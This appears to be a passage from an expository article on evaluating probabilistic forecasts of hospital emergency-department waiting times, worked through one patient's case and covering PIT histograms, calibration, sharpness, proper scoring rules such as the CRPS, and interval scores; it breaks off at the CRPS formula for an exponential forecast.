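# Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts of Waiting Times

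## What a waiting-time forecast predicts and how it can be checked

A waiting-time forecast estimates how long someone will wait for an event. In a hospital emergency department, the event is usually the start of treatment, and the forecast is usually one number, such as "90 minutes". A probabilistic forecast gives the chances of different waits, such as a 90% chance of seeing a doctor within three hours or a 38% chance of waiting more than two. A single number is easy to check because its error is the difference in minutes between the forecast and the actual wait. A stated chance is harder to check because the patient either waits more than two hours or doesn't, and neither outcome shows whether 38% was right.

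### One patient, several waits

A 90-year-old man registered at the emergency department of the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford at 19:39 on 9 April 2018. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department*, Arora, Taylor and Mak (2023) call him John and use his visit to illustrate their forecasts. Patients at this department give their details and the reason for their visit at the reception desk, then take a seat. At 19:57 a nurse did John's initial assessment, which sorts patients by urgency, and put him in the category "major injury". He went back to the waiting area, and his treatment began at 21:23. The hospital's system holds a timestamp for each of these events.

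John waited 104 minutes from registration to treatment and 86 minutes from assessment to treatment. Arora and colleagues forecast both waits, the first at registration and the second at assessment. In their data, the two waits averaged 86.9 and 72.5 minutes. These averages cover different groups of patients, because 52,725 of the 334,635 people in the study started treatment without an initial assessment and so had no second wait. The team focused on the start of treatment because earlier studies suggest that patients mind the time before it more than the time after. Registration to the start of treatment is a sensible default meaning for "waiting time", and a forecast that uses any other pair of events should name them.

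Official statistics use many other pairs of start and end points. The *Waiting times overview* from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency, measures from the first recorded contact with staff, which may be registration or triage (sorting by urgency), until a doctor, nurse or other health professional begins care. A US federal quality measure, set out by the government's eCQI Resource Center, counts a failure when a patient waits more than 60 minutes from arrival for a place in a treatment room. The choice can change the count a good deal. NHS Providers, which represents English hospital trusts, reports that in January 2026 71,517 patients waited at least 12 hours between the decision to admit them and their admission. Counted from arrival, 192,168 people spent more than 12 hours in the larger and specialist emergency departments that month.

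Length of stay, unlike waiting time, runs until the patient leaves the department, so it includes treatment, tests and any wait for a bed. Half of Australian patients in 2024–25 began care within 18 minutes, but according to AIHW's *Time spent in emergency departments* the median stay was 3 hours 48 minutes. England's four-hour standard also applies to the stay. NHS England's *Statistical commentary May 2026* (2026) compares the percentage of patients admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours with a target of 95%. A forecast of the wait can inform a forecast of the stay. Arora and colleagues used data on past patients to estimate how often a wait of a given length led to a stay of more than four hours. For John, whose predicted wait was 105 minutes, they put that risk at 10.8%.

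### Why waits are hard to predict

Waiting times are right-skewed, meaning that most are fairly short and a few are very long. According to NHS England (2026), the median time to treatment in England in May 2026 was 61 minutes, and 95% of the patients who received treatment waited no more than 5 hours 32 minutes. If waits were spread symmetrically around 61 minutes, none could exceed 122 minutes, because nobody waits less than zero. A bell curve therefore fits waiting times poorly. One fitted to the Oxford waits, which have a mean of 86.9 minutes and a standard deviation of 64.9, gives about 9% of patients a negative wait.

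Waits also depend on when the patient arrives. In Oxford they were typically longest between about 8pm and 2am, and longer at weekends and on Mondays than on Thursdays. John arrived on a Monday, shortly before the hours when waits were typically longest. Waits are also autocorrelated beyond this daily and weekly pattern, meaning that when one patient waits a long time, the next few probably will too. Recent waits therefore help predict the next ones, which is why even a simple average of them has some predictive value.

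The hospital also treats urgent patients first, even if they arrive later. John's wait therefore depended partly on people who had not yet arrived when he registered, so even complete data about the waiting room at 19:39 could not have determined exactly how long he would wait.

### What one number leaves out

When John registered, the Oxford model used the time and day, his age and sex, the staff numbers and the state of the queue to produce a point forecast (a single number) of 110 minutes. He waited 104 minutes, so the forecast was off by only six. The model had also produced probabilities for three bands: 18% for a wait under 45 minutes, 44% for 45 to 120 minutes, and 38% for anything longer. Someone who heard only "110 minutes" could reasonably plan on starting treatment within two hours, but if these probabilities were right, there was a 38% chance of a longer wait.

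People given a single number tend to supply their own margin of error, as Arora and colleagues note from earlier research, but they have little to base it on. It is also not obvious whether that number should be the mean or the median, and a patient looking at a screen cannot tell which one is shown. The mean is higher because a few very long waits pull it up. In the years used to build the model, the median Oxford wait was 73 minutes, roughly a quarter of an hour below the overall mean. The median is the better choice if the aim is a small average error size, and the mean is better if the aim is a small average *squared* error, which gives large errors more weight.

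At the initial assessment the model produced a second forecast, using the nurse's findings and a new count of the queue. The new point forecast was 79 minutes from assessment, and the actual wait was 86. The probabilities for the three bands became 30%, 49% and 21%. John's forecast risk of a long wait therefore fell from 38% to 21%, but some of that fall comes from measuring the wait from assessment instead of registration, which moved the two-hour mark from 21:39 to 21:57.

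### The terms, with John's numbers

A *predictive distribution* is a forecast that gives a probability to every possible waiting time. F(t) is the forecast probability of a wait of at most t minutes. For John at registration, F(45) was 0.18 and F(120) was 0.18 + 0.44 = 0.62. The Oxford model builds F from the recorded waits of earlier patients, giving more weight to those whose circumstances resembled the new patient's.

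For a given probability, the forecast's *quantile* is the number of minutes that the patient's wait has that probability of not exceeding. The 62% quantile of John's forecast was 120 minutes. The 50% quantile is the median.

A *prediction interval* is a range with a stated probability of containing the wait, and that probability is its *nominal level*. For John, 45 to 120 minutes was a prediction interval with a nominal level of 44%. Forecasters more often quote 90% intervals, which can run from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

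*Coverage* is the share of observed waits that fell inside their forecast intervals. If a hospital gives 90% intervals to 1,000 patients and 850 of the waits fall inside them, coverage is 85%, below the nominal 90%. The intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

*Calibration* is the wider idea of agreement between all the stated probabilities and what happened. Among many patients with a 38% chance of waiting more than two hours, about 38 in every 100 should do so. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so it can be assessed before any patient has seen a doctor. For example, a 90% interval from 40 to 160 minutes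 is sharper than one from 10 to 250. Neither sharpness nor coverage is enough on its own. A forecast can be precise and wrong, and a hospital that told every patient "between zero and 14 hours" would cover nearly every wait without giving anyone useful information.

A flexible model can closely match the waits it learned from and still predict new ones poorly. To check a model fairly, forecasters set aside a *test period*, a stretch of data not used to build the model. Arora and colleagues built their model on data from 2014 to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018.

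They also compared it with *benchmark forecasts*, simple methods that a more complicated one should beat. The usual benchmark is a rolling average of the last four hours, the conventional choice among US emergency departments that publish their waits. If five patients in that window waited 50, 60, 70, 90 and 180 minutes, the rolling average is 90 minutes. If the five waits are treated as equally likely, they also give a crude predictive distribution, with an 80% chance of a wait of 90 minutes or less. Without a benchmark, small errors may only mean that the waits were easy to predict, as they are at a quiet hospital compared with a busy one. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide to checking forecasts, warns that some weather forecasts are more accurate simply because the weather was easier to forecast.

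### Why it takes many forecasts to check any

In December 2011 the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), at Columbia University, forecast a 75% chance of above-normal rain over parts of the Philippines. About 85% more rain fell than usual. IRI's *The Truth About Verification* does not claim this as a success. Neither the rain nor a drought could have shown whether the forecast was right, because it also left a 25% chance that rainfall would not be above normal.

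John's case is the same. His wait of 104 minutes fell in the most likely of the three bands, which is only weak evidence for the forecast. If he had waited 150 minutes, he would have been in a band with a 38% chance, which would hardly have refuted it. A single outcome can prove a probabilistic forecast wrong only if the forecast probability of that outcome was zero.

A collection of forecasts can be checked by comparing the number of long waits they predict with the number that occur. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a forecast 38% chance of waiting more than two hours. If the forecasts are right and the waits are independent, about 380 patients will wait that long, and the count will fall between 350 and 410 about 95% of the time. A count of 520 would be strong evidence against the forecasts. With only ten patients, chance could easily produce five long waits instead of the expected four.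 The patients do not need identical forecasts, because the chances can be added: 100 patients at 20% and another 100 at 60% should produce about 80 long waits in total.

The assumption of independence doesn't hold in emergency departments, though, because waits cluster. One bad night can push fifty people past two hours, and those fifty provide much less evidence about a forecast than fifty patients from fifty different nights. A thousand patients from one week in January therefore make a weaker test than a thousand spread over a year.

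### Three ways to judge, and what all of them must settle

Statisticians broadly share this vocabulary but differ over what makes a forecast good. Gneiting and colleagues want predictive distributions that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. A second approach ranks forecasts by a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution, so one number reflects both calibration and sharpness. The third, conformal prediction, sets the width of intervals from past errors and guarantees their coverage on average, provided that the order of the cases carries no information. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) applies this method to ambulance journey times. The approaches overlap, and Gneiting and colleagues also use proper scores to rank competing forecasts.

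A hospital that adopts any of the three still has to decide which simple forecast the new one must beat, and whether 90% coverage over the whole year is good enough if coverage on Saturday nights is only 70%. It also needs to know how closely its timestamps match patients' actual waits, and how to account for patients who gave up and went home, whose records show only a minimum for how long they would have waited.

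## The case for calibration first and sharpness second

Gneiting and colleagues describe their aim as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration comes first because it lets people use a stated probability without adjusting it. If only 70% of waits fall inside a hospital's "90%" intervals, patients can't correct for the error because they don't know how large it is.

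The emphasis on calibration is older. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, argued that an evaluator should look only at the forecasts and the outcomes, however the forecasts were made. The same test would then apply to a nurse's estimate and a statistical model. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, gave a reason for testing whether a forecast matches the true distribution. People who act on a forecast do at least as well on average with the true distribution as with any other, however much each kind of error matters to them. Nobody observes the true distribution, so the test has to be indirect.

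### PIT values

Both works used the *PIT value* (probability integral transform), which is the probability F(y) that the forecast F gave to a wait no longer than the observed wait y. For John's wait from registration, it was between F(45) = 0.18 and F(120) = 0.62. A value near 0 means the wait was short relative to the forecast, and a value near 1 means it was long.

If the forecasts are right, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A correct forecast gives a 10% chance of a wait at or below its 10% quantile, and these waits have PIT values of 0.1 or less. The same is true for every other percentage, so each tenth of the scale should contain a tenth of the patients. The main advantage is that this works even if every patient has a different forecast, so a 20-minute wait on a quiet morning and a three-hour wait on a Monday night can be put on the same scale.

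The PIT values should come from a test period. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that values computed on the data used to fit the model tend towards one half, because fitting moves the forecasts towards those observations.

Hospital timestamps add a small complication. Times such as 19:39 and 21:23 give waits in whole minutes, so F rises in steps. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-evaluation software, warns that PIT values for whole-number outcomes are uneven even when the forecasts are ideal. The usual remedy is a randomised PIT value:

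u = F(y − 1) + v × [F(y) − F(y − 1)]

Here v is a random number between 0 and 1, and F(y − 1) is zero for a wait of zero minutes. Suppose a forecast gives a 55% chance that the recorded wait is at most 103 minutes and a 56% chance that it is at most 104. A patient who waits 104 minutes then gets a random value between 0.55 and 0.56, so two analysts can get slightly different histograms from the same data. They can avoid this by spreading each patient's count evenly over the range from F(y − 1) to F(y). *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that this is the same as averaging over infinitely many random draws.

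The adjustment hardly matters when each minute carries 1% of the probability. Forecasts made from a handful of recent waits need a different tool, the rank histogram, which weather forecasters use for small sets of simulated outcomes. In the rolling-average example, the five recent waits ran from 50 to 180 minutes. If those waits and the next one come independently from the same distribution, the next wait is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth among the six. It should therefore fall between 50 and 180 minutes only about 67% of the time, because that range covers four of the six ranks.

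### Reading the histogram

Gneiting and colleagues find that 10 or 20 bars are generally enough. With 1,000 independent patients and ten bars, each bar should hold about 100 patients, though the count will usually vary by chance between 81 and 119. The histogram also gives the coverage of any interval between matching quantiles. For example, the coverage of an 80% interval from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile is the share of patients in the middle eight bars.

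A U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, because too many waits land in the extremes of the forecast distributions. A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide. A slope means that they are biased. If the bars rise to the right, too many patients waited longer than their forecasts suggested, and if the bars fall to the right, the predicted waits were too long.

These readings can mislead, because a U shape can also come from biases that vary between cases, as Hamill (2001) showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. Suppose a hospital's forecasts are an hour too short on half of all days and an hour too long on the other half. Waits then pile up at both ends of the histogram, just as they would if the forecasts had too little spread. Widening the intervals might flatten the histogram but would leave both errors in place.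 Hamill also showed that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram, a finding that led Gneiting and colleagues to add sharpness.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

They built a simulation around Hamill's example. In each of 10,000 cases, the computer drew a number m from N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from N(m, 1). The number m stands for everything that anyone could know in advance, such as the state of the weather or, for present purposes, of the waiting room. Four imaginary forecasters then predicted the outcome:

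- The ideal forecaster knows m and issues N(m, 1), the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores m and always issues N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of all outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster knows m but mixes the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster knows m but picks at random from three wrong forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but a variance of 1.69.

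| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, 50% | Average width, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 |

All four PIT histograms look flat, and coverage is close to nominal for every forecaster. Hamill's forecaster isn't perfectly calibrated, but the share of its PIT values below any given point is off by at most 0.32 percentage points, which is too little to notice in 10,000 cases. The forecasters differ more clearly in the width of their prediction intervals. Because the climatological forecaster ignores m, its 90% intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

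### Three kinds of calibration

To explain how bad forecasts can pass, Gneiting and colleagues distinguish three kinds of calibration. Gᵢ is the true distribution of patient i's wait, Fᵢ is the forecast, and Fᵢ⁻¹(p) is the forecast's quantile at probability p. Each kind is a condition on an average over n patients as n grows.

- *Probabilistic calibration*: (1/n) Σ Gᵢ(Fᵢ⁻¹(p)) → p for every p. On average, the true chance of a wait at or below the forecast's 90% quantile is 90%, and likewise for every other quantile. This is the condition that a flat PIT histogram checks.
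- *Exceedance calibration*: (1/n) Σ Gᵢ⁻¹(Fᵢ(x)) → x for every x. Take a threshold of 120 minutes and find the probability that each forecast gives to a wait of at most 120. Then find the wait that has this same probability under the true distribution. Those waits must average 120 minutes.
- *Marginal calibration*: (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(x) and (1/n) Σ Gᵢ(x) approach the same limit for every x. The average forecast distribution matches the overall distribution of waits, so the forecasts predict the right total number of waits over two hours, over three hours and so on.

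A forecaster can satisfy any combination of the three kinds of calibration. The ideal forecaster satisfies them all, and the unfocused forecaster only the first. An evaluator can check marginal calibration by plotting the average forecast distribution against the observed waits. In the simulation, the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's both fail this check, but the climatological forecaster passes. The climatological forecaster does fail exceedance calibration, but that has no obvious version for real data, where the true distributions are unknown.

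Marginal calibration by itself is a weak condition. A hospital could give each patient a very narrow forecast centred on a wait picked at random from last year's records. If waits had not changed since then, the average forecast would match the overall distribution of waits almost perfectly, even though each individual forecast would be worthless.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that a forecaster who maximises sharpness subject to calibration produces the ideal forecast. They left open which kind of calibration this requires, and gave examples in which a forecaster satisfies one of the three conditions and is still sharper than the ideal. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, supplied the missing condition, *auto-calibration*. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. *Regression Diagnostics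 meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves that auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration.

The conjecture then has a short proof. Under any proper scoring rule, the average penalty of an auto-calibrated forecast equals the penalty we would expect if the forecast were true. This expected penalty depends only on the forecast and is smaller for more concentrated distributions, so it measures sharpness. Among auto-calibrated forecasts, the sharpest therefore has the lowest average penalty. No forecast made from the same information can have a lower average penalty than the ideal one, so the ideal forecast is also the sharpest.

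### Quiet hours and busy hours

Suppose that half of an emergency department's patients arrive in quiet hours and half in busy hours. Waits are exponential in both, with a mean of 30 minutes in quiet hours and 120 in busy ones. (If the mean is m, the chance of waiting longer than t minutes is e^(−t/m).) A forecaster who ignores the state of the department gives everyone the same pooled distribution:

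F(t) = 1 − ½e^(−t/30) − ½e^(−t/120)

Every patient gets the same 80% interval, from 5 to 194 minutes, which are the 10% and 90% quantiles of this distribution. The interval covers 80% of all waits, but 84% in quiet hours and 76% in busy ones. In quiet hours, 15.8% of waits are shorter than the lower end and almost none exceed the upper end. In busy hours, 19.8% exceed the upper end, so nearly one patient in five waits more than 194 minutes, when the forecast implied one in ten. These errors cancel over all patients, so 10% of waits fall outside the interval at each end and the whole PIT histogram is flat.

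A forecaster who accounts for how busy the department is gives an 80% interval of 3 to 69 minutes in quiet hours and 13 to 276 minutes in busy ones. Each interval covers exactly 80% of the waits in its hours. The intervals are 66 and 264 minutes wide, an average of 165, compared with 189 for the pooled forecast.

The pooled forecast corresponds to the climatological forecaster. It is even auto-calibrated, because everyone receives the same distribution and the waits of all patients together follow it. But it fails exceedance calibration. The waits with a true 10% chance of being exceeded are 69 minutes in quiet hours and 276 in busy hours, which average 173, while the pooled forecast puts the 10% threshold at 194. An evaluator who thought to split the patients into quiet and busy hours would also find the problem. An evaluator who looked only at the overall histogram would need the widths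 to tell the two forecasts apart.

### Whether independence makes sharpness unnecessary

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, object that the 2007 simulation is unrealistic for forecasts made in sequence, and conclude that "there is no need for a subsidiary criterion of sharpness". Economists had long asked for independent PIT values as well as a flat histogram when each forecast looks one step ahead, so that a high value doesn't make another high value more likely. The simulation drew a new m each time, so a forecaster who ignored m left no pattern in the sequence.

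Diebold and colleagues had shown that checking the extra requirement can reveal faults that the histogram misses. They simulated 8,000 financial returns with calm and volatile spells, and used the first half to estimate the overall distribution. As a forecast for the second half, this distribution gave an almost perfect histogram of PIT values. But the squared deviations of those values from their mean were strongly correlated over time, because extreme values came in clusters.

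The pooled waiting-time forecast would fail the same check. Its PIT values average 0.35 in quiet hours and 0.65 in busy ones, so the values for two patients from the same quiet or busy spell have a correlation of about 0.27. In a real department, low and high values would occur in long runs.

But waits overlap, so even ideal forecasts can produce correlated PIT values. A bus crash that brings in twenty casualties at 20:00 can lengthen the waits of everyone already in the room, and no forecast made at 19:30 could have allowed for it. Diebold and colleagues suggest handling such overlaps by splitting the sequence into sets of cases spaced far enough apart. For waiting times, that would mean comparing patients who weren't waiting at the same time.

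Tsyplakov's more damaging answer to Mitchell and Wallis is that independence shows only that the forecaster has made good use of past outcomes, and a forecaster may have other information. If the two groups in the example are instead urgent and less urgent patients who arrive in random order, still with mean waits of 30 and 120 minutes, the pooled forecast has a flat histogram and independent PIT values. Yet it ignores urgency, which any triage nurse could see. Sharpness therefore isn't redundant in an emergency department, where much of the useful information concerns the individual patient.

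### Coverage and width at several levels

The practical form of this approach is a table with coverage next to average width. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) recommends reporting both, together with PIT values and proper scores. The table should include several nominal levels, because a forecast can be right at one and wrong at another. For the quiet and busy hours it looks like this:

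| Nominal level | Pooled coverage, quiet | Pooled coverage, busy | Pooled width (minutes) | Average width using the state (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 43% | 79 | 82 |
| 80% | 84% | 76% | 189 | 165 |
| 90% | 92% | 88% | 274 | 221 |

Both forecasts have exactly nominal coverage overall at all three levels. Surprisingly, the worse forecast has the narrower interval in the 50% row. The pooled distribution has many short waits close together, so its middle half is narrow, while the 50% interval for busy hours is 132 minutes wide and raises the other forecast's average width. The type of interval also matters. If the hospital gave only an upper limit with an 80% chance of being met, the pooled limit would be 116 minutes, and the limits for quiet and busy hours would be 48 and 193 minutes, an average of 121.

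Average width at a single level can therefore put two perfectly calibrated forecasts in the wrong order. Variance puts them in the right order here. The pooled distribution has a variance of 9,675 squared minutes, while the forecasts that use the state have an average variance of 7,650. Gneiting and colleagues prove that a probabilistically calibrated forecast that is the same for everyone can never have a smaller variance than the true distributions have on average. In this example, the gap of 2,025 equals the variance of the two group means, which each lie 45 minutes from the overall mean of 75 (45² = 2,025).

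Variance also fits Tsyplakov's proof, because it is the expected squared error of the forecast's mean when waits are drawn from the forecast distribution. The width of a 50% interval isn't the expected penalty of a proper score, so the proof doesn't cover it. But variance depends heavily on rare, very long waits, and *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) calls the choice of averaged variance "somewhat arbitrary". Widths in minutes are easier for hospital staff to interpret. A sensible report would give widths at several levels and add one measure for the whole distribution.

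An average width also hides differences between patients. No one in the example receives an interval 165 minutes wide. Gneiting and colleagues recommend a *sharpness diagram*, which uses box plots to show how widths vary across forecasts.

Interval widths are comparable only between forecasts with similar calibration, because anyone can narrow an interval by accepting lower coverage. Without any new information, the hospital could cut the upper end of the pooled interval from 194 minutes to 100, which would reduce the width from 189 minutes to 95 and coverage from 80% to 66%.

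Real forecasts rarely have identical coverage, so an evaluator has to decide whether their coverage is similar enough to compare interval widths. Gneiting and colleagues compared 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm in the north-western United States. The 90% intervals from a standard time-series model averaged 6.55 metres per second wide and covered 90.4% of outcomes. Those from a newer model, which also used readings from weather stations elsewhere in the region, averaged 5.31 and covered 88.4%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the newer model's intervals would need to be about 5% wider, or about 5.6 metres per second, to reach 90% coverage. They would still be clearly narrower than the standard model's, so the difference in calibration doesn't affect the ranking.

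### Trading calibration for narrower intervals

The wind comparison was easy because the intervals were much narrower and lost little coverage. The rule to maximise sharpness subject to calibration gives no guidance on harder cases, such as how many minutes narrower an interval must be to justify 85% coverage instead of 90%. Taken literally, the rule excludes almost every forecast, because perfect auto-calibration may be out of reach, as Tsyplakov notes.

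*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) argues that forecasters face this trade-off all the time. A model with more inputs usually contains more information, but it also has more ways to go wrong. The paper extends the 2007 simulation with a forecaster who sees m only through random noise but treats the noisy reading as exact. If the noise has a variance of ½, this forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.29 wide and cover only 82% of outcomes, while the climatological forecaster's are 4.65 wide and cover 90%. Applied strictly, the rule favors the climatological forecaster, even though that forecaster's average squared error is higher (2.0 versus 1.5).

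The best reply is to repair the forecasts' calibration before comparing them. In Pohle's example, the noisy forecaster can move each central estimate a third of the way back to the long-run mean and raise the stated variance from 1 to 1.33. The 90% intervals then cover 90% and are 3.80 wide, still much narrower than 4.65, and the average squared error falls to 1.33. The comparison then no longer involves a trade-off between calibration and sharpness.

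The PIT histogram can guide such repairs. Diebold and colleagues note that if a tenth of the scale contains 20% of the PIT values, the forecaster can double the probability of those waits and rescale the rest by the same rule. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018) similarly argue for looking beyond scores, which can hide the direction of a bias. A hospital that knows only its average penalty can't tell whether to lengthen its forecasts or widen them.

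But repairs rely on past errors, so they can fail when a department changes its staffing or layout, and Diebold and colleagues warn that with little data the repaired forecast may be worse than the original. Some miscalibration will remain, and Diebold and colleagues show that no ranking of two wrong forecasts can suit every user, because users differ in which errors matter more to them. Someone who wants to move the car without missing the call needs the lower end of the interval to be right, while a manager planning for the four-hour standard cares about the upper end.

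A proper score settles such cases by setting how much miscalibration counts relative to a lack of sharpness, and Gneiting and colleagues used one for their final ranking of the wind forecasts. In practice, then, their approach is more useful for deciding what to check and fix first in a forecast than as a complete rule for choosing between forecasts.

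## The case for ranking forecasts by a proper score

Supporters of proper scores want a single average penalty to decide between forecasts, even when one has better coverage and the other has narrower intervals. They also value that forecasters can't expect to lower their penalty by stating probabilities they don't believe.

### Why honesty pays

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review of the theory, give the standard definition. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for the forecast F when the wait is y, and let S(F, G) be the expected penalty when waits follow the distribution G. The score is *proper* if

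S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reverse the sign so that higher scores are better. Here lower is always better.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, shows how this works for a yes-or-no event. If the forecast chance is p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

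q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. For example, John's forecast chance of waiting more than two hours was 38%. If that was the true chance, stating it has an expected penalty of 0.236, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.38 for stating 0%.

This holds only on average. John waited less than two hours, so a forecaster who had said 0% would have received no penalty for him, while the honest forecaster received a penalty of 0.144. Over many such patients, the dishonest forecaster would have a worse average score than the honest one.

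### How other measures can be gamed

If a hospital is judged on how close its coverage is to 80%, it can tell eight patients in ten that they will wait between zero and 24 hours, and the other two that they will wait exactly zero minutes. Its coverage will be close to 80%, but patients will have learned nothing about their waits. If the hospital is judged only on the width of its intervals, it can give every patient an interval of one minute.

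Using average coverage and average width together is better, but a forecaster can game that too. In the earlier emergency department example, waits are exponential with a mean of 30 minutes in quiet hours and 120 in busy ones. Suppose the hospital must quote each patient an upper limit, must keep to it for 80% of patients overall, and wants the lowest average limit. The true 80% quantiles are 48 and 193 minutes, which average 121. Quoting 76 and 137 minutes instead lowers the average to 106 and still covers 80% of patients overall. But it covers 92% in quiet hours and only 68% in busy ones, so the hospital improves its average by misleading patients who arrive in busy hours.

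Gneiting and Raftery found a similar problem in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a series that was harder to predict at some times than others. They compared three kinds of 95% interval, all with coverage close to 95%. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79, but it shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. The intervals from the true distribution had an average width of 4.00. A proper score for intervals, explained below, correctly ranked these above the narrowest kind, with an average penalty of 9.55 compared with 10.64.

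An improper score can also look sensible. Meteorologists have used one that rewards a forecast for the probability it gave to values close to the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure, each based on five computer runs. They multiplied the spread of the five runs by a factor r to get the stated uncertainty, then looked for the r with the best average score. Typical errors were about 1.55 times the typical spread, so r should have been above 1. The best r was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.02 under the improper score, which amounts to claiming near certainty. A hospital would encourage the same overconfidence if it rewarded forecasters for the probability they gave to waits within ten minutes of the actual one.

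### The CRPS

A predictive distribution contains a yes-or-no forecast for every threshold, such as the chance that treatment starts within 30 minutes or within 31. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier penalties over all thresholds x:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if treatment has started by x minutes and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is proper because the true distribution has the lowest expected Brier penalty at every threshold. The score is in minutes because it integrates a unitless penalty over thresholds measured in minutes.

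Suppose a forecast treats the five recent waits from the rolling-average example (50, 60, 70, 90 and 180 minutes) as equally likely, and the next patient waits 104 minutes. Between 60 and 70 minutes, F is 0.4 and the patient is still waiting, so this interval adds 0.4² × 10 = 1.6 minutes to the score. Between 104 and 180 minutes, F is 0.8 and treatment has started, so this interval adds (1 − 0.8)² × 76 = 3.04 minutes. The total over all intervals is 21.2 minutes.

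A second formula gives the same number:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the actual wait, here 44.4 minutes. The second is a credit for spread, here 23.2 minutes. Without this credit, forecasters would score best by putting all the probability on the median, which would hide their uncertainty.

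A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error. This lets hospitals compare a single number with a whole distribution on the same scale. The rolling average of 90 minutes was off by 14 minutes for this patient, which is better than the distribution's score of 21.2, but only the average over many patients matters. The comparison is fairest if the single number is the median, because absolute error is a proper score for medians, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes.

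The CRPS also has a theoretical justification. It belongs to a family called kernel scores, which are built from average distances in the same way as the second formula. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to a constant factor, it is the only kernel score for a single number that doesn't depend on where the scale starts and that changes in proportion to the unit. Switching from minutes to hours divides every CRPS by 60, so the ranking stays the same.

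### Scores for quantiles, intervals and densities

If the hospital quotes only an upper limit, it can use the *pinball loss*. For a quantile q with stated probability τ, the penalty in minutes is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

If the forecast 90% quantile is 100 minutes, a patient who waits 110 minutes adds a penalty of 9, and one who waits 90 minutes adds a penalty of 1. Raising the forecast quantile q by one minute lowers the penalty by τ for each patient who waits longer than q and raises it by 1 − τ for each patient who doesn't. These changes balance when a share τ of patients wait no longer than q, which is the definition of the true quantile. The score is proper because the total penalty is lowest at that point.

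The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ PL_τ(F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ

Here PL_τ is the pinball loss at probability τ. For a point forecast, every quantile is the same number and the average weight on the error is one half, so doubling the average loss gives the absolute error again. Some evaluations leave out the factor of two. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, cite a 2014 energy forecasting competition whose scores were half as large as they would have been with the factor included.

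The *interval score* applies to a range from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, where l and u are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles:

IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l
IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u
IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

The interval score is also in minutes. A 90% interval from 40 to 160 minutes has a penalty of 120 if the wait falls inside it. A wait of 170 minutes adds 20 for each of the ten minutes outside the interval, for a total of 320. The score is proper because it equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval.

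The *logarithmic score* is −log f(y), where y is the actual wait and f is the forecast's probability density, the probability per minute around each wait. It is strictly proper but isn't measured in minutes. It is also *local*: it depends only on the density at the actual wait, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting probability on waits close to it.

### Computing the CRPS

For many standard distributions the integral has an exact solution. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, collect these formulas in a guide to their software. For an exponential forecast with mean m, the CRPS is

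y − 2mF(y) + m/2

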